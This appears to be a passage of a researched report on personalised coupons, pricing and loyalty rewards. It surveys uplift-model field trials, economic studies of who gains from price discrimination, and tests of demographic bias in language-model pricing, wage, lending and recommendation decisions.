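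An offline comparison suggests that the language model is not unusually good at predicting responses. Before the live test, the team compared it with an uplift random forest, an established method that averages the estimates of many decision trees. Both ranked lapsed customers by how much a single fixed promotion would affect them, and the team checked the rankings against a randomised trial. The language model did about as well as the forest on two measures of the whole ranking, but worse on the uplift among the 30% of customers ranked highest, whom a limited budget would reach first. The forest had the advantage of training on earlier randomised trials, whereas the language model had learned only from ordinary sales records. The language model's main benefit to iFood seems to be that it can handle many discounts, meals and kinds of customer without a separate experiment for each.

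### A coupon trial on 20 million customers

The largest of these trials, reported in *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025), used no language model. It took place at a large US online home decor retailer that emails customers a daily coupon for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off the whole order. In May and June 2024 the retailer randomly split 20 million customers into two halves. One half received coupons chosen by the researchers' algorithm, and the other received coupons from the existing system, which grouped customers mainly by how long they had been with the retailer and how much they spent.

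The algorithm estimates each customer's chance of buying with a 15% coupon and how strongly that chance depends on the size of the coupon. In its basic form, it then picks the coupon with the highest expected revenue. The retailer keeps 80 cents of each dollar with a 20% coupon and 90 cents with a 10% coupon, so the larger coupon brings in more revenue only if it raises the customer's chance of buying by more than one-eighth. It would raise customer A's chance by about one-fifteenth, from 0.75 to 0.80, and double customer B's. If those were the only two coupons, the algorithm would give A 10% off and B 20% off. Staff can also increase the weight that the algorithm places on the cost of discounts, and during the trial they adjusted this weight daily to match the old system's budget.

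Over the 11 days for which the retailer shared results, revenue was 4.5% higher with the algorithm, a statistically significant gain, and profit was 5.6% higher. Baek and colleagues attribute the revenue gain to better targeting, with large discounts for customers who needed them and "stingy discounts" for those "going to purchase anyway". The coupon figures support this explanation. The algorithm sent only about 12% more coupons for 12% off than the old system did, but revenue from orders that used them tripled, so it had evidently found many customers who would buy with a small discount.

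The algorithm gave the largest coupons mostly to customers who clicked on the retailer's emails, filled their online carts or had often used coupons before, because the model treated these as signs of bargain hunting. Frequent customers who looked for discounts could also get large ones. Customers who bought without looking, perhaps because they were busy or did not know that other people's coupons were better, tended to get smaller ones. Uplift targeting therefore penalises predicted indifference to discounts, which often but not always goes with loyalty.

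Customers who had recently received a large discount also responded less to the next one, apparently because they had come to expect it. Baek and colleagues modelled this pattern by assuming that a customer remembers the best coupon of the last few days. They prove that, under a mild assumption, the most profitable schedule repeats poor coupons until the customer has forgotten the good one. If the memory lasts three days, such a schedule could be 15% off for three days, 12% for the next three and then 20% for one. The retailer never tested such a schedule.

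The retailer made the algorithm its standard system in August and September 2024, but at the end of the year it decided to stop personalising coupons and offer every customer the largest discount every day. By early 2025 it had phased out the algorithm. The researchers say only that their partner had made personalisation and machine learning a lower priority. A revenue gain measured over 11 days may not predict what a retailer will find worthwhile over a year.

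### Pricing products and simulating shoppers

Language models have also been used to estimate uplift for products rather than for individual customers. In *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to read product titles at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, which can show whether an item is an everyday necessity or a niche purchase. Other software combined this information with numerical data to predict which products would gain most from a discount. Each product's discount was the same for every shopper, so the prices were not personalised.

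The research mainly addressed a flaw that can arise when models learn from text. If staff add the word "clearance" to a product's title after deciding on a discount, a model may learn to recognise discounted products instead of products that respond well to discounts. Feng and colleagues added a penalty during training to discourage this. In tests on past data, the average score for picking responsive products rose from 0.106 to 0.258, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference was not statistically significant.

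In a one-week live test, unit sales under the complete pricing policy were 5.45% higher than under the control, and the total value of sales was 1.91% higher. The average value per unit was therefore about 3.4% lower, because of lower prices, cheaper products or both. Feng and colleagues did not measure profit, and the test does not show how much the language model contributed. A policy like this charges everyone the same price for the same pack, but it can still affect groups differently, since a discount on nappies helps parents most.

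Another approach is to have a language model play the part of the customer. *Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a model trained on the purchases of 1,500 customers of a retailer in Thailand. The model receives a written profile of each customer, covering shopping habits, price sensitivity, response to past promotions, life stage and, where available, demographic details. It can then answer questions such as whether that customer would buy an item at a discount. A retailer could try out promotions on simulated customers before sending them to real ones.

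The model's accuracy varied with the task. In a version that covered 662 customers, extra training on groups of similar customers improved predictions of purchases by 15.2 percentage points but predictions of responses to promotions by only 2.7. The researchers also tested how well the model predicted which shoppers on Lazada, a South-East Asian shopping site, would redeem a voucher. It achieved an AUC of 0.772 without training on Lazada's data, better than the general-purpose model GPT-5.5, and 0.827 with it. On data from another site, Shopee, GPT-5.5 did much better than the researchers' model, with an AUC of 0.825 against 0.65.

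Predicting who will redeem a voucher differs from predicting whose behaviour it will change. In the table above, customer A is more likely than B to use a 20% voucher (0.80 against 0.60), but the voucher changes B's behaviour five times as much. The same simulated shopper could therefore lead to either a loyalty bonus or a loyalty penalty for A, depending on which prediction the retailer asked for.

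Modecrua and colleagues trained the model to rely on a person's own history rather than on stereotypes about people like them. That could reduce one source of discrimination, but they did not test whether the predictions were equally accurate for different groups. The profile can also contain demographic details, so a retailer that used it to choose offers could discriminate directly.

### What the companies measured

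All of this research measured what companies gain from better targeting, or how well a model predicts behaviour. In *FunnelCausalNet*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a hotel coupon model that does not use a language model on about 4.9 million past records from AMap, the map service of the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured bookings, the value of sales and the extra sales per unit of subsidy. They also point out that the customers whose bookings rise most may not be those whose spending rises most. A company that switches from maximising bookings to maximising revenue may therefore move discounts towards people who place large orders, and away from people who would have responded just as readily but have less to spend.

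| Study | Language model | Test | Outcomes measured | Reported split of discounts between customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midavaine and colleagues | Yes | Live, one month | Conversion, promotion cost | None |
| Baek and colleagues | No | Live, 11 days of results | Revenue, profit, use of each coupon | By shopping behaviour |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Live, one week | Units sold, value of sales | None, as discounts were set per product |
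| Modecrua and colleagues | Yes | Past data | Accuracy of predictions | None, as the model made no offers |
| Ramachandiran and colleagues | No | Past data | Long-term customer value | By riding and spending habits |
| Albert and Goldenberg | No | Predicted responses | Extra purchases, net revenue | Only the share with no offer |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Past data | Bookings, value of sales, return on subsidy | None |

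None of the seven reports how discounts fell by race, sex, age or income. This may be partly because many measures of fairness compare a system's decisions with the right answers. One such measure compares how often coupons went to the men and the women they would have persuaded, but nobody knows for certain who those people are. Kadıoğlu and Michalský, who wrote in 2024 that the fairness of uplift models remained unexplored, propose a way to estimate the missing answers. In their example, which uses public data on Starbucks offers, the uplift model selected customers at different rates by age, gender and income, but the measures based on the estimated answers stayed within the limits the researchers treated as acceptable.

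A company can avoid this problem with simpler measures, such as the share of each group that receives a discount or the average discount each group receives, which don't require knowing who would have bought anyway. A gap would show where to look for discrimination but would not prove it, since groups may respond differently to offers. The company must also know which group each customer belongs to. The 61 pieces of data in the home decor retailer's model cover purchases, coupons, emails, website visits and the day of the week, but not age, sex or race. Unless the retailer records or estimates these traits elsewhere, it cannot check whether the coupons favoured one group over another.

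## Economic studies of who gains and who pays more

The engineering trials measured how much companies earn from personalised offers. Economists also try to work out how the offers affect customers, which is harder because nobody can observe the most a person would have paid. They have to estimate it from what people buy at different prices.

An example with three shoppers shows why there can be two true answers to whether customers gain from personalised pricing. Ana would pay up to 10 dollars for an item, Ben up to 6 and Cara up to 4, and each unit costs the shop 1 dollar. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at 6 dollars. Ana and Ben buy, and the shop makes 10 dollars, compared with 9 at a price of either 10 or 4. Ana pays 4 dollars less than she was willing to and Ben pays his maximum, so consumer surplus is 4 dollars.

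Now suppose the shop's records let it tell Ana from the other two, but not Ben from Cara. It charges Ana 10 and the others 4.

| | Single price | Surplus | Personalised price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (would pay 10) | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben (would pay 6) | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara (would pay 4) | 6, does not buy | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All consumers | | 4 | | 2 |
| Shop's profit | | 10 | | 15 |

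Consumers as a whole lose 2 dollars, even though two of the three shoppers face a lower price. Ben gains 2 dollars, Ana loses 4, and Cara, who can now buy the item, gains nothing because she pays exactly what it is worth to her. Profit and consumer surplus together rise from 14 to 17 dollars, because the item is worth 3 dollars more to Cara than it costs to supply. The shop's profit rises by 5 dollars, which is that 3-dollar increase plus the 2 dollars consumers lose.

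### How the same shoppers could gain

Personalised prices can also leave consumers better off, depending on how the shop uses its data to group them. In an example with twelve shoppers, four will pay at most 4 dollars, four at most 6 and four at most 10, and each item costs the shop 1 dollar. At a single price of 6, the shop's profit is 40 and consumer surplus is 16. Now suppose the shop groups all four 4-dollar shoppers with two of the 6-dollar and two of the 10-dollar shoppers. The best price for this group is 4, which earns a profit of 24, against 20 at a price of 6 and 18 at a price of 10. The best price for the other four shoppers is still 6. Everyone now buys, and nobody pays more than before. Total profit rises to 44 and consumer surplus to 24.

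Consumers gain here because the data are imprecise, so some people who would have paid 6 or 10 get the low price. If the shop knew the most each shopper would pay, it would charge that amount, earn 68 and leave consumers with no surplus.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that when a seller has no competitors, dividing its customers in different ways can produce any combination of consumer surplus and profit within three limits. Consumer surplus cannot fall below zero, the seller earns at least as much as it would from its best single price, and the two together cannot exceed the total value of trade. For a large crowd with the same mix as the twelve shoppers, consumer surplus could be anywhere from 0 to 28 per twelve people.

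The proof shows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a company selling customer data to retailers would want to sell as much as it could, whereas one that wanted to help consumers would release the data only in certain groupings. Even the second company would have to randomly assign people with the same willingness to pay to different groups, so some of them would pay more than others.

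### When customers see through the scheme

Loyalty programmes use past purchases to estimate what customers are willing to pay, which gives customers a reason to change what they buy. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) examines a seller that has two chances to sell to each customer and announces its pricing policy in advance.

Suppose ten people each visit a seller twice. Three would pay up to 10 dollars each time, seven would pay up to 4, and the item costs nothing to supply. A constant price of 4 earns 80 dollars and a constant price of 10 earns 60. If the customers think only about today's price, the seller can do better by charging everyone 10 on the first visit and then, on the second, charging 10 to those who bought and 4 to those who refused. This earns 88 dollars and reduces consumer surplus from the 36 dollars it would be at a constant price of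 4 to zero.

The scheme fails if customers look ahead. A customer willing to pay 10 dollars per visit can refuse the first offer, buy for 4 dollars on the second visit and gain 6 dollars. To keep that customer buying on both visits, the seller can charge at most 14 dollars for the two, and its revenue drops to 70 dollars. In this model, such a scheme always earns the average of what the two constant prices would earn, so it can never earn more than the better of them.

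Acquisti and Varian found this result "somewhat disconcerting", because sellers had spent millions of dollars on systems for tracking customers. One explanation for the spending is that many customers do not look ahead, or find it too much trouble to hide their history. In the example, personalised pricing would be profitable if more than five in six customers were like this. Another explanation is that a programme can make later purchases more valuable to customers, for instance through recommendations or faster ordering. The seller can then charge regular customers more, but only if its best customers value the extra service more than others do.

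Members of a loyalty programme can hide a purchase by not using their card, but they then lose the member discount. They also have little reason to hide it unless they know that a purchase may affect their later offers.

### Rival shops and loyal customers

Competition limits what a shop can charge Ana. If another shop sells the item for 7 dollars and she values the time it takes to go there at 1 dollar, the first shop cannot charge her more than 8 dollars. Rivals with good data can also send discounts to each other's customers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that these "poaching" discounts force the original seller to match them and so push average prices down.

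*The Impact of Big Data on Dynamic Personalized Pricing*, a project page of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, partly supports this. It summarises research that applied a model of competing sellers to online sales of smartphones and tablets. Personalised pricing left people with strong brand preferences worse off and people without them better off, and the average consumer could benefit.

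However, rivals may avoid such a price war. In a theoretical model of two firms, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination with Strategic Customer Targeting* finds that each firm profits most by charging personalised prices only to the past customers willing to pay most, and one common price to everyone else, including those it has data on. This extracts more from the keenest customers and weakens competition for the rest.

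Loyalty programmes can make customers less likely to switch to a competitor. *On the Limited Cost of Consistency in Points-Based Rewards Programs* (Hssaine, Hu and Pike-Burke, 2025) cites earlier research on a golf course that gave a free round after ten paid ones. Customers' cost of switching to another course rose with each round they paid for and fell after they claimed the free one. Competition therefore protects members who are close to a reward less than the number of nearby sellers would suggest.

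### The ZipRecruiter experiment

The best-known field evidence comes from *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022), which studied ZipRecruiter, a US online recruitment service whose customers are employers. In September 2015, Dubé and Misra had the company quote randomly chosen monthly prices to 7,866 new customers, mostly small businesses. They used a statistical model, not a language model, to estimate how each business's chance of subscribing depended on the price and on details it gave at registration, such as its state and the benefits it offered employees. They then used these estimates to calculate the most profitable prices.

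| Pricing policy | Monthly price | Share subscribing | Revenue per potential customer | Consumer surplus per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 | – |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, capped | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Compared with the best single price of $327, personalised prices would raise profit by 19% and reduce consumer surplus by 25%. About 63% of customers would pay less, but the others would lose more in total than these customers would gain. ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge anyone more than $499, partly to avoid ill will. With that cap, profit would rise by 8% and consumer surplus would fall by 2%.

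These figures are model estimates. Dubé and Misra tested the policy in a second experiment that autumn, with about 5,300 new small-business customers. Revenue per customer was $22.57 at the old price, $37.79 at a single price of $249 and $41.59 with capped personalised prices. Personalised prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model's revenue predictions were close to actual revenue, which is good evidence that the model works for prices in this range.

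Experiments cannot measure consumer surplus directly, and the 25% loss is the least certain of the estimates. About a quarter of the uncapped prices were above $399, the highest price in the first experiment, so the calculation relies on assumptions about how businesses would respond to prices they had never been offered.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Every personalised price in the model was higher than the $99 ZipRecruiter was charging when the research began. Dubé and Misra instead used $327 as the baseline because they expected an established company to have found its most profitable single price. ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249, and against that baseline the capped personalised prices would reduce consumer surplus by 11% rather than 2%.

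Dubé and Misra also asked whether the gains to the majority could outweigh the larger losses of the minority. Adding up surplus treats a dollar as equally important whoever receives it, so they also tried the geometric and harmonic means, which give more weight to customers who get little surplus. The harmonic mean does this more strongly.

| Comparison | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
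|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised against $327 for all | −25% | +1% | +39% |
| Capped personalised against $327 for all | −2% | +17% | +49% |
| Capped personalised against $249 for all | −11% | −1% | +15% |

A person who cares about equality could therefore prefer personalised prices here. But these averages measure inequality in the benefit from one service, not inequality in wealth. A rich company with little need to recruit would count as a customer with little surplus. In this case, though, the gains may well have gone to businesses with less money, since smaller businesses with part-time jobs tended to gain, while businesses offering full-time jobs with good benefits tended to pay more.

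### How much the seller knows

Dubé and Misra tested whether consumers do better when the seller can use less data by calculating prices from 62 combinations of the registration data. Every combination left consumers with less total surplus than the best single price, but the losses did not rise steadily with the amount of data. Using all the data gave consumers 1.4% more surplus than one version that left out half of the categories. Some kinds of data, including the customer's state, did make consumers worse off. A rule that bans one kind of data could therefore help or harm consumers, depending on the kind.

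Even with all its data, ZipRecruiter would have earned only 30% of what it could earn by knowing the exact maximum each customer would pay. Conversations with language models could give sellers another way to estimate that maximum. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for wireless headphones on behalf of invented consumers. In some versions, the model received only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product. In others, it received a dollar budget and an instruction to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

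With descriptions, the estimates rose by an average of one dollar for each extra dollar of intended willingness to pay, and the average error was $48 on targets between $50 and $500. With secret budgets, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar, and the average error was $92. Removing details such as occupation and lifestyle from the transcripts made little difference, because the buyer's questions and reactions to prices still revealed the limit.

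However, the experiment involved no real shoppers. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a certain willingness to pay, so the experiment shows only that a model can infer what a description was written to suggest. A real consultant, for example, might be saving for a house and refuse to spend more than 60 dollars.

### Prices from supermarket loyalty records

Supermarket records are closer to the decisions loyalty programmes make. In an October 2026 working paper, Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano modelled personalised prices at one US supermarket. *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that they used 2018 purchase records from 20,748 loyalty-card holders in 24 product categories.

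The purchases are real, but the personalised prices and their effects are simulated. With a year of each customer's history, the model's personalised prices raise profit by 7.1% compared with uniform pricing and leave 84.1% of customers better off, but total consumer surplus falls. At most 15.9% of customers are worse off, so their average loss must be more than five times the average gain of those who benefit.

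A larger share of customers gain than at ZipRecruiter, and profit rises less, but both studies show the same pattern as the three-shopper example. The supermarket model leaves out competing supermarkets, so it may overstate how much the shop could charge its keenest customers. It also can't show how shoppers would react if they learned that a neighbour paid less. The retailer would also have to pay for the pricing system and for handling complaints, which would reduce the 7.1% rise in profit.

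### Limits on personalisation

ZipRecruiter's cap protected customers at a moderate cost to the company, which suggests that a rule might do the same. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, studied two rules for a seller without competitors, one limiting the difference between the highest and lowest personalised price and the other limiting their ratio. They prove that, for several common patterns of demand, both rules can shift surplus from the seller to consumers, but reduce total surplus.

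The pattern of demand matters, as the example of Ana, Ben and Cara shows. If the shop may not charge anyone more than 8 dollars, it charges Ana 8 and the other two 4. Consumer surplus is 4 dollars, as with a single price, and Cara can still buy. If prices may instead differ by no more than 4 dollars, the shop earns most by keeping Ana's price at 10 and raising the lower price to 6. Cara no longer buys, and consumer surplus is zero. A limit on the gap between prices can therefore lead a shop to withdraw a discount instead of lowering its highest price.

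A company could also limit itself to a few different offers. *Coarse Personalization* (2022) estimates the effects of using between one and ten promotions, under certain assumptions about how much customers value them. Consumers did best when everyone received the same promotion. Three promotions gave the best combined result for the company and consumers, with the company gaining $22,768 and consumers losing $13,032. The company's surplus was highest with five, by which point consumers were losing more than the company gained.

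There is a mathematical limit on what a company can lose by treating all customers in a points programme alike. Hssaine and colleagues studied schemes that give a free item after a certain number of purchases. With a low threshold, customers buy more often but the company gives away more free items. The best balance differs between customers, so a company might ask one for six purchases and another for twelve.

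Hssaine and colleagues prove that the best set of personalised thresholds earns at most π²/6, or about 1.64, times as much as the best single threshold. In the worst case, a company that uses the same threshold for all members gives up about 39% of the revenue it could have earned, though in their simulations the gap was usually much smaller. The proof assumes a fixed price, so the limit does not apply to personalised coupons. They also mention earlier work on offers meant to keep customers from leaving, where the possible gain from personalisation had no upper limit.

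A company must also experiment to learn how customers respond, but raising the threshold during the experiment would devalue points that members have already earned. Hssaine and colleagues designed a method that only ever lowers the threshold. Its guaranteed limit on lost revenue is twice that of a method that can also raise the threshold. With both methods, the average loss per day shrinks towards zero over time, so a company can find a good threshold without devaluing members' points.

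### Do personalised discounts help poorer shoppers?

CCIA, a trade group, argues that price-sensitive customers are often poorer, so personalised discounts tend to reach people for whom a saved dollar matters more. The argument has merit. If Cara's limit is 4 dollars because she has little money, she goes without when the single price is 6 dollars. CCIA also says that shops are unsure of each customer's limit and often price below their best guess, which would let Cara pay less than her limit. That saving would presumably shrink as the shop's predictions improved.

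CCIA's evidence is weaker than it sounds. It cites a randomised trial at "a large digital platform" in which over 60% of "individual consumers" paid less, mainly those with tighter budgets or less urgent needs. This appears to be the ZipRecruiter study, whose customers were businesses. That study's figure of 63% is also based on comparing the model's prices with a single price of $327 that ZipRecruiter never adopted.

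Willingness to pay reflects income and need, but also what else people could buy, what they are used to and how much time they have to compare prices. The shop could charge Ana 10 dollars whether she is well off or has no car and no other shop within walking distance. In the US home decor trial, the largest coupons went mostly to bargain hunters. Someone with two jobs may need a discount more than a bargain hunter does but have less time to look for one.

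Earlier research also suggests that willingness to pay may be only loosely linked to income. Dubé and Misra cite one study in which demographic information was "only of limited value" for personalising the prices of branded consumer goods, and another which estimated that using demographics alone would have raised Netflix's profit by 0.8%. If income largely determined what people would pay for such things, demographic data would probably be more useful. Income may matter more for expensive purchases, where a budget is a firmer limit.

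Personalised pricing could lower prices for most poorer shoppers and still make them pay more as a group. Suppose ten poorer shoppers each buy an item at 6 dollars. The shop then cuts the price to 4 dollars for the six who could easily shop elsewhere and raises it to 10 for the four who could not. The six save 12 dollars in total, and the four pay 16 dollars more. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to compare what people at each income level pay with what they would have paid at a single price. Neither the ZipRecruiter estimates nor the reported supermarket results make that comparison. A shop that wants to help poorer customers can instead advertise a discount for anyone who receives a state benefit, which would also go to the four who could not easily shop elsewhere.

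## Tests for discrimination between customers

A shop that gives some customers bigger discounts than others may end up favouring one race, sex or age group. Whether this is discrimination depends on what equal treatment means. It could mean leaving the protected trait out of the system's data, or making the same offer to two customers who are identical apart from that trait. It could also mean giving each group the same distribution of prices, so that if a fifth of men get 2 dollars off, a fifth of women do too.

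### Why leaving out the trait is not enough

Suppose a retailer sends a $2 coupon to every customer who lives near a rival store. In one group of 100 customers, 80 live near the rival, and in another group of 100, 30 do. The average discount is $1.60 in the first group and $0.60 in the second, although the retailer never used group membership. A paired test that changed only a customer's group would miss this gap, because finding it requires comparing average discounts across the groups.

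The retailer could answer that it was responding to competition and would have sent the same coupons whoever lived there. But if past discrimination shaped where people live, the coupons pass on some of its effects.

Leaving a trait such as gender out of a pricing model can make prices less equal. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found evidence that an online lending platform's risk model overestimated how often women would default and underestimated how often Black borrowers would. As a result, women paid higher interest rates on average than others who were equally likely to default, and Black borrowers paid lower rates. A model that took race and gender into account could have narrowed these gaps, but US law would treat using those traits as discrimination.

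Discounts can be equal across groups in amount or in benefit. *Uplift modeling with continuous treatments* (2024) tested limits on the gap between groups in each, using a system that decides how large a treatment, such as a discount, each person gets. Stricter limits on either gap reduced the total uplift.

### The cost of equal price distributions

Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, worked out how a monopolist would set prices if it had to offer two groups the same distribution of prices among customers who cost the same to serve. The monopolist may still charge more to customers who cost more to serve.

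Suppose a shop has four customers, two in each of two groups, and sells an item that costs it 1 dollar. Without the rule, if the shop knew the most each customer would pay, it would charge them that amount. Under the rule, every price it offers to a customer in one group must also be offered to a customer in the other.

| | Willing to pay | Price without the rule | Price with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
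| Group L, first customer | 2 | 2 | 10, does not buy |
| Group L, second customer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Group H, first customer | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Group H, second customer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shop's profit | | 19 | 17 |
| Consumer surplus | | 0 | 1 |

The shop earns the most by pairing the two customers in the middle and charging both 5 dollars, then pairing the other two and charging both 10. The rule costs the shop 2 dollars. A customer in group H pays 1 dollar less, and the shop loses the other dollar because a customer in group L can no longer afford the item. The rule was meant to protect group L, but the group's other member pays the same as before.

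Strack and Yang prove that the same pattern holds in their general model. Customers with low willingness to pay drop out, those with high willingness give up all their surplus, and those in between keep some. Either group can gain more than the other. The larger a group's share of the seller's customers, the more closely the seller fits its prices to that group and the less surplus the group keeps. The group willing to pay more may be richer or have fewer alternatives, so it could be the one the law is meant to protect.

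They also consider a stricter rule, under which both groups must buy equally often and at the same prices. Compared with the first rule, this benefits the group willing to pay more and harms the other group. A single price for everyone would also satisfy the first rule. In the example, the best single price is 5 dollars, which would give consumers a surplus of 6 dollars and the shop a profit of 12 dollars. Equal price distributions can therefore leave the shop with most of its gain from personalisation.

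### Prices and pay rates suggested by language models

Few controlled tests require a language model to name a price for a customer. The closest to retail is part of *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), which puts 39,150 questions about pay and prices in India to each of nine models. In some questions, a freelance software developer asks what to charge a customer for a job such as building a website. The job stays the same while the customer's caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of home town changes.

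Across the whole test, answers to otherwise identical questions differed by 20.2% on average. The average gap ranged from 8.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for the Indian model Sarvam 105B. For most models, the largest gaps were between urban and rural people.

The 20.2% is not an estimate of how much more one customer would pay than another, because only 8% of the questions vary the customer's identity and most of the others are about salaries. The measure also does not record the direction of a gap. If a model quotes rural customers 10% more for one job and 10% less for the next, both count as gaps of about 10%, although they nearly cancel out.

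Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time). The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The two models with the largest gaps were the least consistent. The rankings agreed more than chance would explain, but many of the differences do not consistently disadvantage the same group.

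Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai, in *When AI Sets Wages*, had eight language models suggest hourly rates for 60,000 real freelancer profiles, then changed one detail at a time. They report detailed results for GPT-4o and similar patterns for the others. Changing a first name from male to female made no significant difference, but GPT-4o suggested an average of $19.07 for freelancers in the Philippines and $39.40 for the same profiles with the United States as the location. It also suggested about 46% more for a 60-year-old than for a 22-year-old, though a second set of averages in the paper implies about 35%.

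Neither gap is clear evidence of prejudice. The models had instructions to take location into account. The researchers had also deleted every reference to years of experience, so the model may have used age to estimate experience.

### Mortgage decisions

Mortgage tests are useful here because an interest rate is a personalised price. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took real US loan applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what rate. The main model they tested, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher on average for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. To have the same chance of approval, Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 52 points higher.

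The approval gap between Black and White applicants was 8.5 percentage points for those with average credit scores and 13.3 for those with low scores. Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Lenders would not normally give a model the applicant's race, but gaps also appeared when the only clue to race was a name or a city. In data on real loans, Black and White borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind on payments, so differences in risk do not appear to justify the higher interest rates for Black applicants.

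*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) tested neighbourhood as a proxy for race or ethnicity. Four small open models were given 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They were then given each application again with the details of a mostly White area that had a similar income level and was in the same city region. Three of the models rejected the original version more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic areas of New York.

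The fourth model, Mistral-7B, rejected the two versions about equally often, so comparing only its decisions would not have revealed the differences in the reasons it gave. It gave more reasons for rejecting the original. Among rejected applications from Hispanic areas of New York, it cited "Other", which an applicant can hardly contest, for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White-area versions.

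These results probably overstate the effect of a postcode alone, because the application stated the area's minority population as a percentage. It also left out credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with fuller information. All four models are much smaller than those a large lender would probably use.

### Products, messages and complaints

A language model can also treat customers differently without changing a price. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, 15 times each. Distinctive words in the recommendations included "beard" and "balm" for Black customers, "facial" and "tea" for Asian customers, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" for White customers. After the researchers removed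 explicit references to race and gender, a simple classifier could still identify the race from the text with 98% accuracy.

However, the instructions named the group and told the model to explain why each product would suit its members, which encourages stereotyping. A shop's AI assistant would usually also have the customer's purchase history, and the study does not show whether the model would still stereotype a customer whose purchases contradicted the stereotype. The study did not test prices or discounts.

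Language models can also word messages differently for different groups. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), three language models wrote more assertive messages for men and younger people, and warmer, softer ones for women and older people. The study measured style rather than persuasion, so it does not show that either style led anyone to spend more.

Handling complaints resembles giving loyalty rewards, because a company decides whether to give an existing customer money. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested three models on 1,000 US complaints about financial companies. Two of the models had first rewritten each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact. Complaints written in styles that suggested an older, better-educated or higher-status customer did slightly better overall,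 but no group was more than half a percentage point more likely to receive money than another.

Individual decisions varied much more. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the model. Some rewrites altered a fact, but the inconsistency remained when Priest excluded those flagged by an independent check. The models did respond to what they read, since changing the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as the largest gap between writing styles. Customers seem to be at risk less from a steady bias than from the chance that a differently worded complaint would have brought a refund.

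### No test of loyalty rewards

No published controlled test appears to have checked which members of a loyalty programme a language model gives discounts, coupons or points. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) covers hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers changed the names on synthetic profiles to suggest different races and genders, and collected 7,909 decisions from four models. The only consistent differences were small and appeared in hiring, where names that suggested White men received the lowest scores.

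*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) uses a task closer to dividing a promotion budget. Lukk had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education, whose names suggested different races and genders. When only the names differed, most models gave everyone the same amount. When the requests also described different situations, the average gap between White claimants and other racial groups was $121. With four claimants, an equal share would be $2,500.

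The reason for the need mattered more. People whose problems had an outside cause, such as a lay-off, received $469 more on average than people whose problems came from their own choices. But charitable giving is a poor guide to retail discounts, because retailers target customers whose behaviour a discount will change rather than those who need the money.

Two other tests involve personalised prices but do not measure fairness. *PrefBench* (2026) has a language model negotiate with simulated buyers and scores it on results such as profit and completed deals. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a model chooses a product and a price for each customer. The paper warns that groups of similar customers can overlap with protected groups even when the model sees no personal traits, and recommends that companies monitor price gaps.

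### Instructions to be fair

A retailer might hope to prevent discrimination by telling the model to be fair. Several of the tests tried this, with mixed results.

| Test | Instruction | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, interest rates by race | Use no bias | 0.35 points | 0.14 points |
| Cohen and colleagues, pay by country | Ignore location (strongly worded) | 107% | 25% |
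| Cohen and colleagues, pay by age | Ignore age (strongly worded) | 46% | 43% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, rejections by Llama-3.1-8B | Ignore the neighbourhood | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues, rejections by Llama-3.1-8B | Act as a fair-lending examiner | 12.0 points | 14.1 points |
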